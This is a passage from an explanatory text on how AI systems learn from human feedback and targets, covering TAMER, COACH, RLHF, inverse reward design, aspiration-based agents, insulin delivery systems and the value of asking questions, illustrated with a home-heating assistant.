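Here π is the agent's current policy, V^π(s) is the return it can expect from state s by following π, and Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows π. Suppose the heating assistant has been letting the house fall to 16 °C. The user thanks it for an evening at 18 °C, but complains about the same temperature once the assistant reliably keeps the house at 20 °C. TAMER would blend the two reactions into one middling estimate for 18 °C. COACH uses the thanks to move the policy up from 16 °C and the complaint to keep it from slipping back.

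MacGlashan and colleagues also found a case in which TAMER unlearned what its trainer had just praised. They taught a wheeled robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, which TAMER added together. A later single reward was lower than TAMER predicted, so it lowered its estimate for staying still, and the robot drove off. In COACH, by contrast, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely.

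The dog experiment is good evidence that people judge behaviour relative to what they expected, but it fits the advantage formula less well. When a passable dog repeats its usual route, the advantage is about zero, yet people gave it an average of −18.3. This was lower than the average for a good dog that had got worse, though the difference was not significant. People may have been losing patience with the passable dog. In the robot trials, COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, but one of the researchers did the training and used the strategies that COACH was designed to exploit.

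Later researchers extended both methods to richer inputs. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Deep TAMER*, adapted TAMER to high-dimensional states, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) tested a version of COACH that learned in Minecraft from raw pixels. More recently, Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, proposed combining explicit feedback with people's non-verbal behaviour so that a robot can adapt to them during an interaction.

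### Comparisons, hypothetical behaviour and examples of success

Someone who trains a TAMER or COACH agent has to watch it almost continuously. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) greatly reduced this work. A person compared pairs of short segments of the agent's behaviour, the program fitted a reward model to the choices, and the agent trained against the model for as long as it needed. People gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach complex new behaviours.

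The segments usually began in different situations, because the researchers did not assume that they could reset the environment at will. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a choice harder to interpret. If the resident prefers a mild Tuesday to a freezing Monday, she may be judging the weather more than the boiler. The reward model has to separate the two, which it can do only if its inputs include the outdoor temperature.

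Reward modelling of this kind became a standard way to train language models, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have since replaced many single comparisons with rankings of several answers, which yield more judgements for each prompt a person reads. Some have also dropped the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit people's choices. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this direct approach was rare for years before developers revived it for language models. It removes a step, but the designer still needs an assumption about how choices reflect preferences. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built in 2025 instead estimates the player's goal and updates that estimate during the game.

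In all these methods, a person judges what the agent has already done, so the pipes have to freeze before anyone can label that outcome as bad. With ReQueST, the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), people judge hypothetical behaviour instead. The program first learns a model of the environment and uses it to generate situations the agent might encounter. The user labels these, and the program fits a reward model to the labels before the agent acts in the real environment. In simulated tests on handwritten digits, two-dimensional navigation and a car-racing game, ReQueST needed fewer queries than the baseline methods, learned about unsafe states without visiting them, and exposed errors in the reward model that an agent would have exploited.

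ReQueST has to balance realism against information, because the most informative hypothetical may be one that could never happen. It also assumes that the user can judge the hypotheticals she is shown. The resident can safely say that a bedroom at 5 °C would be unacceptable, but she may be wrong about whether she would mind 17 °C, because she has to imagine a sensation that she could have reported on the night. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) also queries a user about generated states, but it starts from an expert's demonstration, so less has to be learned from the labels alone.

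For jobs with a clear end, the user can label outcomes as successes or failures. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this approach in robotics to Fu and others, who trained a reward model on such labels in 2018. A robot that trains against this kind of model tends to find false positives, outcomes that the model scores as successes although the job isn't done. For example, a model that has learned what a laid table looks like from above might classify a plate balanced on a fork as a success. In 2019, Singh and others had the robot query the user during training so that she could correct these mistakes, which also reduced the number of successful examples she had to supply at the start. In software, a program's own tests can often replace the user's verdict, as in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' 2026 experiments, but no equivalent test exists for a user's comfort.

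### What silence means

Most of the time the resident says nothing. Her silence is easier to interpret when the only button is labelled "too cold" than when she can both praise and criticise. TAMER doesn't update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left, satisfied with the result. Recording silence as a score of zero will gradually erase what a program learned from earlier praise.

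Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, gave silence its own report model. Let ε be the probability that the trainer misjudges an action, μ⁺ the probability that she stays silent about an action she thinks right, and μ⁻ the probability that she stays silent about one she thinks wrong. Then

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

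P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose a trainer nearly always praises correct actions and seldom criticises wrong ones, with ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. The trainer stays silent with probability 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after a wrong one, so silence lowers the agent's belief that the action was correct from 50% to 18%. If the trainer mostly criticises instead, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, silence raises that belief from 50% to 82%. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, the agent learns nothing from silence about whether the action was correct.

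In Loftin and colleagues' user studies, participants taught an animated dog to chase rats from a field. 125 participants mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones, 93 usually responded to both, 6 mostly punished wrong actions, and 3 rarely responded. In the first study, the new algorithm learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a program that ignored the trainer's silence and 19% for one that scored it as zero.

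The algorithm behind that result had μ⁺ and μ⁻ set to the same number, so it learned nothing from silence, and the result does not show the value of interpreting it. The algorithm's advantage probably came from treating praise as evidence about which action was right, rather than as an amount to add up. In the second study, which is more relevant, a version that estimated each trainer's habits from her own record learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version with fixed, equal rates.

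Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) came to a different view of silence in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Their 26 participants rated recorded moves in the game Pac-Man and stayed silent on 30% of them. The agent learned best when it counted silence as approval, even for participants who had just heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the recorded moves were mostly sensible, and labelling them all "good" worked better than labelling them all "bad". The result may therefore reflect the quality of the moves more than what participants meant by their silence.

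These studies don't support a default meaning for silence. A designer can estimate what each person's silence means by counting how often that person responded when the right action was already clear. For the resident, the model must also include a state in which she isn't at home.

### Labels that go missing for a reason

Satisfied people often stop giving feedback, which can make an improving system look worse. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) ran into this in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* with Cobot, a program in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Every few minutes Cobot could raise a topic, introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room, start a "roll call" word game, or keep quiet. Users could reward or punish it, and it also counted a hug or a spank as a weaker signal. In five months it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from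 254 people. Nearly a fifth of this feedback came from one person, "User M". To keep people who gave a lot of feedback from dominating, Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room.

The average reward fell over the five months, although Cobot had learned the preferences of its most active trainers. For User M, it chose roll calls 99% of the time, in line with that user's rewards. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users grew bored with jokes they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot.

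An example with invented numbers shows how satisfaction could have this effect. Suppose that in May users like 50 of every 100 actions, reward 40% of those, and punish 20% of the rest. Cobot receives 20 rewards and 10 punishments, an average of +0.10 per action. By October they like 80 of every 100, but reward only 5% of those because good behaviour has become normal, and still punish 20% of the rest. Cobot now receives 4 rewards and 4 punishments, so the average falls to zero even though users like more of its actions.

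Users M and S, whose records Isbell and colleagues examine most closely, gave less feedback as Cobot learned to please them. This fits the explanation that satisfied users stop giving feedback, but boredom would also reduce it, and the researchers concede that changes in taste were difficult to quantify. Reward counts can't separate the two explanations, but asking a few of the quiet users would help.

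The heating assistant could make the opposite mistake and heat too often. Suppose the resident is cold in 20 of 100 half-hours, and she answers a prompt 75% of the time when she is cold but only 25% of the time when she is comfortable. The assistant collects 15 "cold" labels and 20 "comfortable" ones, estimates that she is cold 43% of the time instead of 20%, and burns too much gas. Collecting more labels this way would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate without correcting the error.

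If the designer knows the response rates, she can recover the true counts of 20 and 80 by dividing 15 by 0.75 and 20 by 0.25. But she can't work out the rates from the labels alone, because a resident who is cold 43% of the time and answers 35% of all prompts, whatever she feels, would produce the same counts. The designer also needs a few randomly chosen half-hours in which the resident always answers, perhaps because she has agreed to a short survey each month. These labels show how often the resident is cold, and comparing them with the ordinary ones gives the response rates.

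Designers sometimes try to avoid missing labels by using signals people give off anyway. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, judged a chatbot's messages by the length and sentiment of the replies they received. Human evaluators preferred the resulting models to the original overall, but some of the signals led to undesirable messages more often. A long reply can come from an absorbed user or an annoyed one, so the designer still needs a report model to interpret it.

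### When the rater's own state changes the answer

So far the resident's preferences have been fixed and only her reporting has varied. But a person's judgements also depend on her hidden state. She may be tired, ill or in a bad mood, and the reward model usually has no variable for this.

Suppose she compares an evening at 21 °C with one at 19 °C. When she is tired, the warmer evening's return is two points higher; when she is rested, it is two points lower, because the heat makes her drowsy and she thinks of the bill. With β = 1, she chooses the warmer evening 88% of the time when tired and 12% of the time when rested. If half of her answers come from each condition, she chooses it 50% of the time overall. A reward model fitted to the pooled answers will assign the two evenings equal returns, although she strongly prefers one of them on any given day, and collecting more answers in the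 same way will not correct the error.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) adds such states to the theory of learning from feedback by letting the reward depend on a state the learner can only partly observe. In the heating problem, tiredness would become part of the hidden state, and the assistant would keep a belief about it, as it does for cold. The time of day or a late return from work could then help it predict which preference applies.

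The designer still has to decide what the extra state affects. Tiredness changes what is good for the resident, so the assistant should heat the house more when she is tired. If she is furious with her broadband provider and marks everything down, only her reports have changed, and the assistant should discount them. The labels may look identical in the two cases, but one way to tell them apart is to ask her about the same evening the next day. If she has rested and still says the extra heat was right for that night, tiredness belongs in the reward function. If she takes back her complaint once the broadband works again, her mood belongs in the report model.

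## Letting the person set the target

The resident could choose the temperature herself, which would leave the designer much less to interpret, but her mood may still affect the number she picks.

When a person sets a thermostat dial, she gives the assistant a set point, a value to hold until she changes it. She could also give it a goal state to bring about once, such as a bedroom at 19 °C by ten o'clock. A written rule limits what the assistant may do while pursuing a target, for instance "never run the boiler after midnight" or "spend no more than £5 a day on gas". An adjustable weight, such as a slider between comfort and economy, changes how much comfort the assistant gives up to save money.

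The assistant can learn the target from any of these, but not the current state, so a target works only if the assistant can measure the distance to it. If the dial is set to 21 °C and the thermometer reads 19 °C, the distance is two degrees. If the thermometer breaks, the dial is useless. The midnight rule needs a clock, and the spending limit needs a gas meter and the current tariff. The slider needs measures of both cost and comfort, but the assistant has only a measure of cost, so moving the slider towards "comfort" will probably just raise the temperature.

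### Stand-in variables

She can't set the dial to "comfortable", so she gives the assistant a temperature instead. She chooses 21 °C because she has found that she is usually comfortable at that temperature. The number is a reliable stand-in for comfort only in conditions like those in which she worked it out.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to keep her room at 21 °C on an October evening, when the humidity is 50% and she is wearing a jumper. The jumper makes the room feel two degrees warmer to her, so it feels like 23 °C. On a January evening she is in a T-shirt and the humidity has fallen to 30%, which makes the room feel one degree cooler, so the same 21 °C feels like 20 °C. The room now feels three degrees cooler than she wanted, but the assistant measures an error of zero. A better controller wouldn't fix this, because it would only hold the room more steadily at 21 °C. Unlike the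 failures that Goodhart's law describes, this one can happen without anyone optimising the stand-in hard.

With a humidity sensor, the assistant could correct one of the three missing degrees. The other two depend on her clothes, which it can't detect.

If she turns the dial up from 21 °C to 24 °C, she gives the assistant a new set point and also labels 21 °C as too cold for that evening's conditions. An ordinary thermostat stores only the set point. An assistant that also recorded the time and humidity of every change could learn that she turns the heat up when the air is dry, and do it for her.

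These labels need a report model, as other labels do. Some people turn a thermostat to 25 °C because they think the room will warm up faster, although a simple on/off boiler produces heat at the same rate either way. An assistant that assumed they wanted the room at 25 °C would learn the wrong preference. If someone who is cold puts on a jumper instead of adjusting the thermostat, the assistant receives no label.

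### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and an algorithm that adjusts the dose to bring glucose towards a target. On many systems, the user can set that target. The sensor's reading shows how far glucose is from the target, much as the thermometer's reading does for temperature in the heating assistant.

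The sensor cannot detect that the user is about to eat. Insulin from a pump acts slowly, so a system that waits for glucose to rise responds too late. Users therefore usually announce the meal, typically by estimating its carbohydrate content, so that the pump can give a dose (a bolus) in advance. In addition to the target, the user is then supplying a label about an outside fact. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports that every commercial system needed some form of carbohydrate entry for the best results, and that as of January 2026 no manufacturer had regulatory clearance for one that worked without meal announcements.

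Overstating a meal can be more dangerous than understating it. Suppose a user needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. If she enters a 60-gram meal as 40 grams, the dose is two units short, and the pump can make up the difference once her glucose rises. If she enters 80 grams, she gets two units too many, which the pump can't take back. It can only cut her background insulin, and her glucose may still fall dangerously low.

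Trials usually report time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

Rough meal announcements can work nearly as well as careful ones. In the *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, 43 people aged 12 to 20 spent three months choosing from personalised meal sizes and three months counting carbohydrates. Their time in range was 69.9% with meal sizes and 70.7% with counting, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.4 points worse to 1.1 points better with meal sizes. But *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a trial of another system, the MiniMed 780G, in which adolescents' time in range was 73.5% when they chose one of three fixed amounts and 80.3% when they counted, a difference of more than an hour and a half a day.

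The trials don't show why the results differ, since the participants and algorithms differed too. They do suggest that a designer can't assume precise reports help every system equally, and has to test how much they help her own. Even with fixed amounts, the MiniMed users spent more time in range than the SMASH participants did with careful counting.

It is harder to establish how much leaving out the announcement altogether worsens glucose control. *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* cites studies of insulin pump users that linked missed meal doses to an average rise of 0.3 percentage points in HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous months. People who forget doses may also manage their diabetes less closely in other ways, so the missed doses may not account for the whole rise. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*,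 adults using an automated system ate a standard meal without a bolus on two separate days. Over eight hours, their glucose was in range 39.9% of the time with standard insulin and 49.3% with a faster-acting kind. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072), and the trial had no day with a bolus for comparison, so it can't show how much missing one worsens control.

Lal and colleagues describe a more direct comparison, the CLOSE-IT trial of AndroidAPS, an open-source system that runs on a phone. Adults announced their meals for 12 weeks, then half of them, chosen at random, stopped for another 12. At the end, glucose was in range 66% of the time for those who had stopped and 69% for those who had continued. After adjustment, those who had stopped spent 2.2 percentage points less time in range, or about 32 minutes a day, with a confidence interval from an hour and a half less to 24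 minutes more. These results are preliminary, the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, and one of the review's authors is affiliated with OpenAPS, the project behind the algorithm. In a smaller trial, 16 adolescents at a residential camp spent three-day periods announcing meals with carbohydrate counts, announcing them with rough descriptions, and not announcing them. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three conditions, but the trial was too small to detect a modest difference.

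The OpenAPS algorithm doesn't need meal announcements because it reacts quickly to an unexplained rise in glucose. It gives a series of small boluses while reducing the background insulin, so that more of the insulin acts early. The user still has to report exercise, which changes how much insulin she needs.

Other systems give the user a different control. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes CamAPS HX, which requires no meal announcements but has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" functions that make the algorithm more or less aggressive. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reviews a trial of the same software in which 26 adults on dialysis spent 52.8% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 37.7% on conventional insulin therapy. This is good evidence that automation without announcements works better than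 manual treatment, but it doesn't show whether announcements would have improved the result further, particularly for people with type 1 diabetes.

A system can also detect a missing report afterwards from the variable it measures. In *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses*, observers searched children's records for usual mealtimes with no bolus and a sharp rise in glucose within an hour. The heating assistant could likewise infer an open window when a room cools faster than the weather explains. Both inferences come after the trouble has started, so announcements are most useful when the system responds slowly. Radiators take a while to warm a house, so the resident may well find it worthwhile to announce that she will be home early.

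### Telling a feed what to show

The distance to a target is harder to measure in recommender systems, which select videos or posts for each user. A user who asks to see less of something has usually pointed at one example, and the software has to infer which other items are like it in the way she meant.

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla study, tested YouTube's recommendation controls using data from 22,722 volunteers. In a randomised experiment, Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the user had already rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented only 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

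The order makes sense if each button's effect depends on what the software can check. It can identify a video's channel exactly, but a click on "Not interested" may be about the topic, the presenter or the lurid title. Even the channel rule lets through similar videos from other channels. YouTube may also simply have given the weaker buttons little influence, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Mozilla's measure is also only a proxy, because research assistants and a machine-learning model judged which videos were similar, and someone who rejects one video about a medical mishap may be glad to watch another.

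Since late 2025, several platforms have let users describe what they want in words. Instagram's Your Algorithm, which launched in the United States in December 2025 (The National, 2026), shows a user the topics that shape her video feed and lets her edit them. She can therefore see and correct part of what the software has inferred about her. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) introduced a tool for its text-based network Threads. A user writes a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and says what she wants more or less of, and her feed changes for three days. In June 2026, Threads added a private version in which requests last one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. Social Media Today describes a similar test at YouTube and the use of the chatbot Grok to refine users' interests on X.

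These tools convert the user's words into something the software can measure, whereas a thermostat leaves the resident to convert comfort into degrees. The conversion should be easy for "more baseball". For "less stressful news", another of Ammon News's examples, the software has to estimate what this particular user finds stressful, and she can't check that estimate the way she could read a thermostat's setting.

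The time limits suit wishes that change quickly, such as a user's wish to avoid posts about a series until she has caught up. They also prevent a forgotten target from shaping the feed for years. But a user who never wants to see gambling posts would have to repeat her request every week.

Meta's announcement doesn't say how much a request changes the feed, so we can't tell from it whether requests in words work better than YouTube's buttons did. An independent test could follow Mozilla's method and randomly assign volunteers to make a request or not. Outside raters would count the matching posts before and after the request expired, and the volunteers would say whether those posts were what they had meant.

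### Treating the target as evidence

A person who writes down an objective leaves out whatever she didn't think of. Suppose the resident tells the assistant in October to keep the temperature near 21 °C and use as little gas as possible. In December, a builder connects the air vents to the assistant. Closing them saves gas but makes the air stale, and her objective includes no penalty for stale air.

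For Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, a stated objective is evidence about the intended one. They assume that the designer of an objective chose it because it produces good behaviour in the setting she had in mind. The agent then works backwards from that choice:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

Here w̃ is the set of weights in the stated objective, and w is a candidate for the weights she really intends. The vector φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that the stated objective produces in the original setting, such as degrees of warmth, units of gas and hours of stale air. So w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is what she wants. The number β measures how good she is at choosing objectives, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every objective she could have written. This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to possible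 objectives instead of evenings.

In October the vents were always open, so no objective she could have written would have led to stale air. What she wrote was therefore equally likely whatever weight she puts on stale air, and the assistant's belief about that weight doesn't change. Suppose the assistant began with an 80% chance that she doesn't mind stale air and a 20% chance that an evening of it loses her five points. If closing the vents saves gas worth two points, the expected gain is 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, and an assistant that maximizes expected gain will close them.

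Uncertainty about the objective doesn't make an agent cautious if it only maximises its average score across the possible objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of plausible objectives and choose the plan with the highest worst-case score. If leaving the vents open scores zero, closing them scores −3 in the worst case, so the assistant leaves them open.

The researchers tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The stated objective omitted lava because the training maps had none, but the test maps were 5% lava. The robot avoided lava far more reliably with inverse reward design than when it took the objective literally, even when it had no lava detector and received 50 raw measurements for each square. The task became much harder for every method when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or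 target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers supplied the objectives themselves, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

The main objection, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise themselves, is that the agent avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. If a neighbour's bonfire filled the street with smoke, the resident would want the vents closed, but a worst-case planner might still leave them open. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the agent will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

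The choice of zero point can also change what the assistant does, even when the person's preferences stay the same. Suppose the assistant counts closed vents as zero. Opening them then gives −2 if she doesn't mind stale air and +3 if she does, so the worst case is −2 and the assistant keeps them closed. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring against the behaviour that the stated objective produced in training, which here means open vents. They say the right choice will probably depend on the situation.

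The method also needs its candidate objectives to include one close to the true objective, and in the original version every candidate is a weighted sum of features. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the true objective can take other forms, as long as the agent can do Bayesian inference over the possibilities. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate objective for each environment and treats each one as an observation of the same underlying aim. An assistant that records the humidity can likewise treat the resident's dial settings of 21 °C in October and 24 °C in January as evidence about one preference, even though they look inconsistent as commands.

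### Reaching a range without maximising

With inverse reward design, the assistant still searches for the best plan, using a more cautious score. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, have the user state a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration set, and design an agent that aims to land inside it. The requirement is

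V^π(s₀) = E[Σₜ f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, sₜ)] ∈ 𝓔₀

where f gives the change in the measured quantities at each step, V^π(s₀) is their expected total from the starting state s₀ under policy π, and 𝓔₀ is the aspiration set. In their example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. An agent that only has to reach a minimum, often called a satisficer, may still go as high as it can. An aspiration set can have an upper limit as well.

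Suppose the house is at 17 °C at eight o'clock and the resident wants it between 20 and 21 °C at ten, a rise of three to four degrees. In each of the two hours, the boiler can be off (no rise), low (one degree) or high (three degrees). The assistant first works out what total rise it can still reach after each action. If it begins on low, the total will be between one and four degrees, depending on the second hour. This includes the range she asked for, so the assistant can choose low, perhaps because it is quieter, and then aim for a rise of two to three degrees in the second hour.

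In the second hour, low adds only one degree. If the assistant would still prefer low, it has to offset that by sometimes choosing high, which adds too much. Choosing each half the time adds two degrees on average, which is just enough.

With several quantities, the range becomes a region. The algorithm approximates what is attainable with a simplex, which is a triangle when there are two quantities. It picks one action freely and one towards each corner, then finds probabilities that keep the average inside the region and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible. Dima and colleagues prove that this always works if the agent has a correct model and starts with an attainable aspiration. The agent can use the remaining freedom to improve safety, for example by favouring actions close to a trusted default policy.

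Because the guarantee covers only the average, the assistant could leave the house at 19 °C on half of the evenings and 21 °C on the other half. The average would meet the resident's target of 20 °C, but she would be cold on half of the evenings. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce this variation. Here, choosing high in the second hour would give 21 °C every time.

A more serious objection is that keeping the wrong quantity within a range can still do a lot of harm. In the earlier heating example, the resident's approval on the night was 4x − x²/2 for x extra degrees, and her judgement after the gas bill was x − x²/2. If the assistant aims for approval between 3 and 3.5, it can add about one degree, which she later judges at about +0.5. It can also meet that aspiration by adding seven degrees, which makes the room so hot that her approval falls back to 3.5. Her later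 judgement is then −17.5, far below the −4 that came from maximising approval. A preference for staying near the usual 19 °C would rule out the seven-degree plan, but someone has to include that preference.

The algorithm also assumes that the agent observes the full state, so, like the thermostat, it needs a measurable distance. The algorithm's range can make a stand-in safer to pursue, but the resident still has to choose the stand-in.

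### Labels and targets compared

Most systems can use both kinds of report, as insulin pumps do. The choice for each quantity depends partly on whether the system can measure it, and partly on these differences:

| | Labels | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Little each time, but the person has to keep answering | One decision, then a readjustment when conditions change; for a hidden quantity, she also has to find a stand-in |
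| Precision | Often coarse ("too cold"), but can describe the hidden quantity itself | Often exact (21 °C), but may describe only the stand-in |
| Delay | A complaint comes after the discomfort; an announcement, such as a meal entry, can come before the event | Available in advance, but the system may not learn that the target is wrong until she changes it |
| Typical failure | The system misreads a missing, biased or repeated report | The system reaches the target while the person is still uncomfortable |

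## Deciding when to ask

Providing labels or targets takes some of the resident's attention, so the assistant needs a rule for when a question is worth asking. A question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. The value of information is the expected improvement in the assistant's decision from having the answer, before subtracting the burden of asking.

### What an answer is worth

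Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the resident is cold at 0.3 and has to decide whether to run the boiler for the next half hour. Leaving her cold has a loss of 10, heating the house when she is already comfortable has a loss of 4, and the right decision has a loss of 0. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 with the boiler off and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 with it on, so if the assistant doesn't ask her, it should run the boiler.

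Now suppose it asks, and her answer is right 90% of the time whether or not she is cold.

| Her answer | Probability of this answer | Chance that she is cold | Better action | Expected cost from this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cold" | 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34 | 0.79 | Heat | 0.07 × 4 = 0.28 |
| "Comfortable" | 0.03 + 0.63 = 0.66 | 0.05 | Leave off | 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 |

The expected cost falls to 0.58, so the answer is worth 2.8 − 0.58 = 2.22. In symbols:

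VOI = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − Eₒ[minₐ E[L(a, s) | o]]

Here L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a in state s, and o is the person's answer. The first term is the expected loss of the best action under the assistant's current beliefs. The second is the expected loss if the assistant hears the answer before choosing the best action, averaged over the possible answers.

If the resident replies to only 60% of prompts, and is equally likely to ignore one whether she is cold or comfortable, each prompt is worth 0.6 × 2.22 = 1.33. The assistant should ask only if the burden of a prompt, including the annoyance when she ignores it, is less than that.

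If her answers are right only 60% of the time, the expected cost after an answer is 2.32, so an answer is worth 0.48 and an attempt to ask is worth 0.29. An answer with accuracy q is worth 5.8q − 3, which falls to zero at about 52%. An answer that is right 51% of the time still carries a little information, but it is worth nothing here because the assistant would heat whatever she said.

The value of asking also depends on how likely the assistant thinks it is that she is cold. If her answers are 90% accurate, an answer can change the decision only when that probability is between about 4% and 78%. If each attempt to ask carries a penalty of 0.5 and she replies 60% of the time, asking is worthwhile only when the probability is between 13% and 60%.

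This calculation covers one answer and one decision, so it can undervalue a series of questions. Running the boiler is worthwhile once the chance that the resident is cold passes 29%. One "cold" answer raises that chance from 3% to only 22%, so a single answer is worth nothing. Two independent "cold" answers would raise it to 71%. Asking once, and again only if the first answer is "cold", is worth 0.20 before subtracting the burden of asking. The second answer would probably have to come from somebody else in the house, because the resident is likely to repeat her first answer.

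### From a perfect oracle to an absent supervisor

The formal models of asking differ mainly in how far the agent can rely on the person. The oracular POMDP, from Armstrong-Crews and Veloso's *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2007), lets it rely on them most. The world gives the agent no observations, but an oracle, which may be a person or a very accurate sensor, will reveal the exact state at any time for a fixed penalty. At each step the agent either acts or consults the oracle. In the heating example, an oracle's answer would be worth the full 2.8.

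Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, replaced the oracle with office workers. A robot that has lost track of its position in a building can ask the person in the nearest office where it is. In their model, the HOP-POMDP (for "human observation provider"), each person has an availability α, an accuracy η and a price λ:

P(correct answer | ask) = αη

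P(no answer | ask) = 1 − α

For the resident, α is 0.6 and η is 0.9. Rosenthal and colleagues count λ only when the person answers, because they assume that an unanswered request bothers nobody. On that assumption, the heating assistant should ask whenever λ is below 2.22. The assumption is reasonable for a robot outside an empty office, but a phone that buzzes at three in the morning can wake someone who never replies.

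Their model also assumes that asking the same person again is useless, whereas a robot can average several readings from a noisy sensor. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action it can without help. They used availability data from a study of 78 offices to plan a route through part of their own building. The robot's best route was longer than the shortest one but passed more people who were likely to be in.

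A designer seldom knows α and η in advance, so the robot estimates them as it works. The robot asks because it doesn't know where it is, so it also doesn't know whose reply it has received. It therefore divides each reply or silence among its possible positions, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. In a small simulation with two people whose true availabilities were 70% and 40%, the estimates reached 67% and 41%. They may not always come so close. If one person is always in and the other never is, the robot will still attribute some of the silences to the person who is always in.

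Learning this way also reduced the robot's reward considerably, to an average of 3.02, compared with 5.58 for a robot that knew the true figures. A robot that never explored averaged 4.74, although it earned very little in runs where it first chose the path with the less available person.

In both models, the robot can ask only where it is. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) simulates a drone that hunts a moving target and can ask an operator about the target's position and movements. The operator can also sketch and name landmarks that are missing from the drone's map. On average, the drone caught the target about twice as often with a person's help as it did alone. Because the comparison was with no help at all, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking at the right moments.

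The assistant may also need to ask how good an evening was, which is a question about the reward rather than the state. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that must pay a cost c each time it wants to observe a reward. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write the agent's total return as

Return = Σₜ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − iₜc)

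where iₜ is 1 if the agent pays at step t and 0 if it doesn't. The reward counts either way. If the resident shivers through an evening that the assistant never asks about, it was still a bad evening.

The usual ways of exploring fail when an agent is penalized for observing its rewards. An optimistic agent assumes the best about untried actions and plans as if those assumptions were true, so it never accepts a penalty to check them. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be worth the same, so it walks to the nearer one without pressing the button and never finds out that the other was worth more.

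Krueger and colleagues show that when an agent chooses repeatedly among the same few options for a known number of rounds, the best strategy is to observe for a while and then stop observing for good. If an observation isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making next round, when the agent will have the same information and less time to use what it learns. They warn that an agent that considers only the next observation tends to stop too early, for the same reason that a single "cold" looked worthless in the heating example.

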